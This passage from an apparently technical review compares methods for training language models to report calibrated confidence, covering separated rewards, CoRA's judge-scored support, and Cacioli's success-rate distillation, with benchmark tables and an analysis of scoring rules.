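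The share of right answers is a steadier guide to how hard the question is, while the result for the individual answer helps the model tell its better attempts from its worse ones. These are averages over the five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Right answers only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| Damani and colleagues' combined reward | 56.5% | 0.139 |
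| Separate rewards | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| Ma and colleagues' method without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

Models trained with separate rewards were hardly better calibrated than those trained with the combined reward, but they were more accurate. The model trained only for right answers reached 60.4% accuracy when it didn't have to state its confidence, so separating the rewards seems to prevent a loss of accuracy rather than make the model more capable. Separation may also have improved how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. On the 2025 AIME problems, the AUROC was 0.951, compared with 0.621 for the combined reward, though that set has only 30 problems.

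In theory, the confidence reward can make a model overconfident. Ma and colleagues prove that the best confidence equals the true probability under a proper scoring rule, such as the squared error, but they train with the absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose six of eight attempts are right, λ is 0.5, and the model can't tell which attempts are right. The target is 0.875 for the right answers and 0.375 for the wrong ones. The average absolute error is lowest when the model always reports 0.875, whereas the average squared error is lowest at 0.75, the true chance of being right.

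The separation prevents the confidence reward from changing how the model reasons, but the model still has the whole trace in its context when it writes its confidence, so a one-sided argument could still raise the confidence it reports.

### Confidence matched to a supported explanation

By contrast, *CoRA* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) aims to train models to be confident only when their written reasoning supports their answers. In one example, a model correctly picks the swallow as the animal whose offspring hatch, but also claims that bats lay eggs. After training, the model instead links the swallow to hatching.

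A judge model, GPT-OSS 20B, scores how well the trace supports the chosen answer, from 0 to 1. It is given the question, the trace, the chosen answer and any available background knowledge, but not the correct answer. Coherence between steps accounts for 15% of the score before any penalties. The rest covers criteria such as the use of evidence, the link from the reasoning to the answer, and the accuracy of facts or calculations.

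Call this support score Q, and let C be the answer probability after the trace, rescaled so that the options add up to 1. A is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The method first calculates how well support and confidence match, limited to the range from 0 to 1, and then the reward:

T = 0.6Q + 0.4C − 0.6 × max(C − Q, 0) − 0.4 × max(Q − C, 0)

R = A(1 + 0.2T) − 0.2(1 − A)C − 0.1 × max(C − Q, 0)

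A right answer receives a reward of 1, plus a bonus for support and confidence that are both high and close together. The penalty for a wrong answer increases with its confidence. Confidence above the support score adds a further penalty, whether the answer is right or wrong.

For an answer with a probability p of being right and a fixed support score Q, this reward favours a confidence C equal to Q if p is above about 0.56, and a confidence of 0 if p is lower. While C is below Q, raising it by a small amount changes the expected reward by 0.16p − 0.2(1 − p) = 0.36p − 0.2 times that amount, which is positive only if p is above about 0.56. Once C is above Q, raising it further always lowers the expected reward. For an answer that is right 65% of the time and has a support score of 0.95, this reward therefore favours a confidence of 0.95, while the squared-error reward would favour 0.65.

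The results on MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, show the same difference between support and truth. Llama 3.1 70B judged the support in these figures, and the gap is the average distance between confidence and support:

| Model and training | Accuracy | Support | Gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B, untuned | 65.0% | 94.9% | 6.1 points | 31.6% |
| Ministral 3 8B, CoRA | 64.6% | 95.0% | 5.1 points | 31.9% |
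| Gemma 2 9B, untuned | 51.8% | 81.5% | 18.3 points | 46.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, right answers only | 54.6% | 82.6% | 16.9 points | 43.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, CoRA | 55.6% | 94.5% | 6.0 points | 42.2% |

Before any training, Ministral's confidence already matched the support for its answers well, yet its ECE was 31.6%. Mean support was 94.9%, so even if every right answer had perfect support, support for the wrong answers must have averaged at least 85%. Traces for wrong answers can therefore look well supported to a judge that doesn't know the right answer, as the first premise of the overconfidence claim requires.

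In Gemma, the gap shrank by two thirds but the ECE fell by only a tenth, and rewarding correctness alone produced most of that fall. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence fell only from about 99% to 98%, while support rose by 13 points, so the gap shrank mainly because the judge found the traces more convincing. By the same calculation as before, the lower bound on average support for wrong answers rose from 62% to 88%. A model's confidence can therefore match the support in its explanations and still be poorly calibrated.

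These figures depend on the judge. With GPT-OSS 20B, support for Ministral's untuned answers was 81.3%, and Gemma's gap fell only from 29.3 to 20.4 points. With Qwen3 32B, support was 88.8%, and Gemma's gap fell from 27.3 to 15.7 points. All three judges rated Ministral's support well above its accuracy.

CoRA had a smaller gap, as judged by Llama, than training on right answers alone in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets, but a lower ECE in only five. On mathematics, it had the lower ECE with every model, possibly because a judge can check calculations without an answer key. The study trained each model on only 200 questions and tested it on 500, so small differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

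C is the probability of the answer after a trace, so conditioning on the answer stated in that trace probably keeps C high however weak the argument is. Training would then find it easier to close the gap between confidence and support by raising support than by lowering confidence. Measuring C with the stated answer masked, as Welch and colleagues did, would show whether the reward works better when confidence can fall.

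### Teaching a model its own success rate

Measuring agreement requires several answers to each question, so it would be useful to train a model to report a similar figure with a single answer. Cacioli (2026) attempted this in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* with Gemma 3 4B, a small model that answered trivia questions without writing a trace. The model answered each question ten times, and Cacioli set its target confidence by the number of right answers, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. This training signal is a success rate, although Cacioli calls it self-consistency. Ten identical wrong answers would get a target of 5% despite agreeing completely.

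The preregistered experiment failed. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, Cacioli used only questions where its most common answer was right. Nearly all the targets were then high, so the model could fit them by always reporting about 95%. The AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The plan called for stopping the project after this result.

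Cacioli then tried again with all 2,000 questions, including 893 where the most common answer was wrong. The AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.701 for a measure based on token probabilities. When Cacioli shuffled the targets among the questions as a control, the AUROC was 0.501, about chance, so the model had learned more than a new format.

The rescued model gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the answers at 5% confidence and 77.1% of those at 95%. The two groups were nearly equal in size, so its average confidence was about 50%, close to its accuracy of 49.7%. It was no longer overconfident on average, but its confidence was too extreme in both groups, with an ECE of about 0.18.

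Cacioli calls this result exploratory because it comes from one model and one training run, using a change made after the first experiment failed. The lower accuracy is also a drawback. Accuracy on MMLU appeared to rise from 54.2% to 77.4%, but a change in the model's response format may explain some of the gain. The failed version is still a useful warning that removing wrong answers from the training data also removes the examples from which a model learns when to be unsure.

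### The signal of truth behind each method

The methods differ most in what they accept as evidence that an answer is right. Suppose an answer has a 65% chance of being right, the trace has a support score of 0.95, and the model has no further information. This is the confidence that each method would favour:

| Method | Signal of truth | Confidence favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF, as tested by Leng and colleagues | A reward model's prediction of human preferences | As high as possible |
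| Leng and colleagues' adjusted score | Whether the reward model's score is above average | 100% or 0% |
| Right answers only | The correct answer | Any, since confidence doesn't affect the reward |
| Shafayat and colleagues | The majority of the model's own answers | None stated, but agreement rises towards 100% |
| Wen and colleagues | How well labels fit together, given the pretrained model | None, since the method only assigns labels |
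| Damani and colleagues | The correct answer | 65% |
| Ma and colleagues | The correct answer, over several attempts | 65% to 100%, depending on λ |
| Xiong and colleagues | The correct answer and a judge's view of the explanation | 95% |
| Cacioli | The correct answer, over ten attempts | About 65% |

Access to the correct answer during training isn't enough to produce calibrated confidence. Training on right answers alone ignores confidence. CoRA uses the correct answer mainly to decide whether a response deserves any confidence, then sets the level based on the explanation. Only a proper scoring rule, or a direct target such as Cacioli's, makes the model's confidence depend on how often its answer is right.

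Such training is hardest to apply to questions without a known answer, such as moral disputes or open-ended advice. For these, developers have to rely on human preferences, judges or the model's agreement with itself, all of which can reward a convincing mistake. They could instead train on questions with known answers, but the effect seems to carry over only partly, since an error of 0.21 remained in Damani and colleagues' tests on other question sets.

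None of these studies tested whether calibration training makes a model less sensitive to the way an argument is written. A researcher could test this by adapting Yoon and colleagues' edited traces, giving a model trained with the squared-error reward both its original traces and versions that lead straight to the same answers. If the model's confidence still rose sharply with the straightened traces, the training would have corrected its confidence figures for its usual style of reasoning without making it better at judging evidence.
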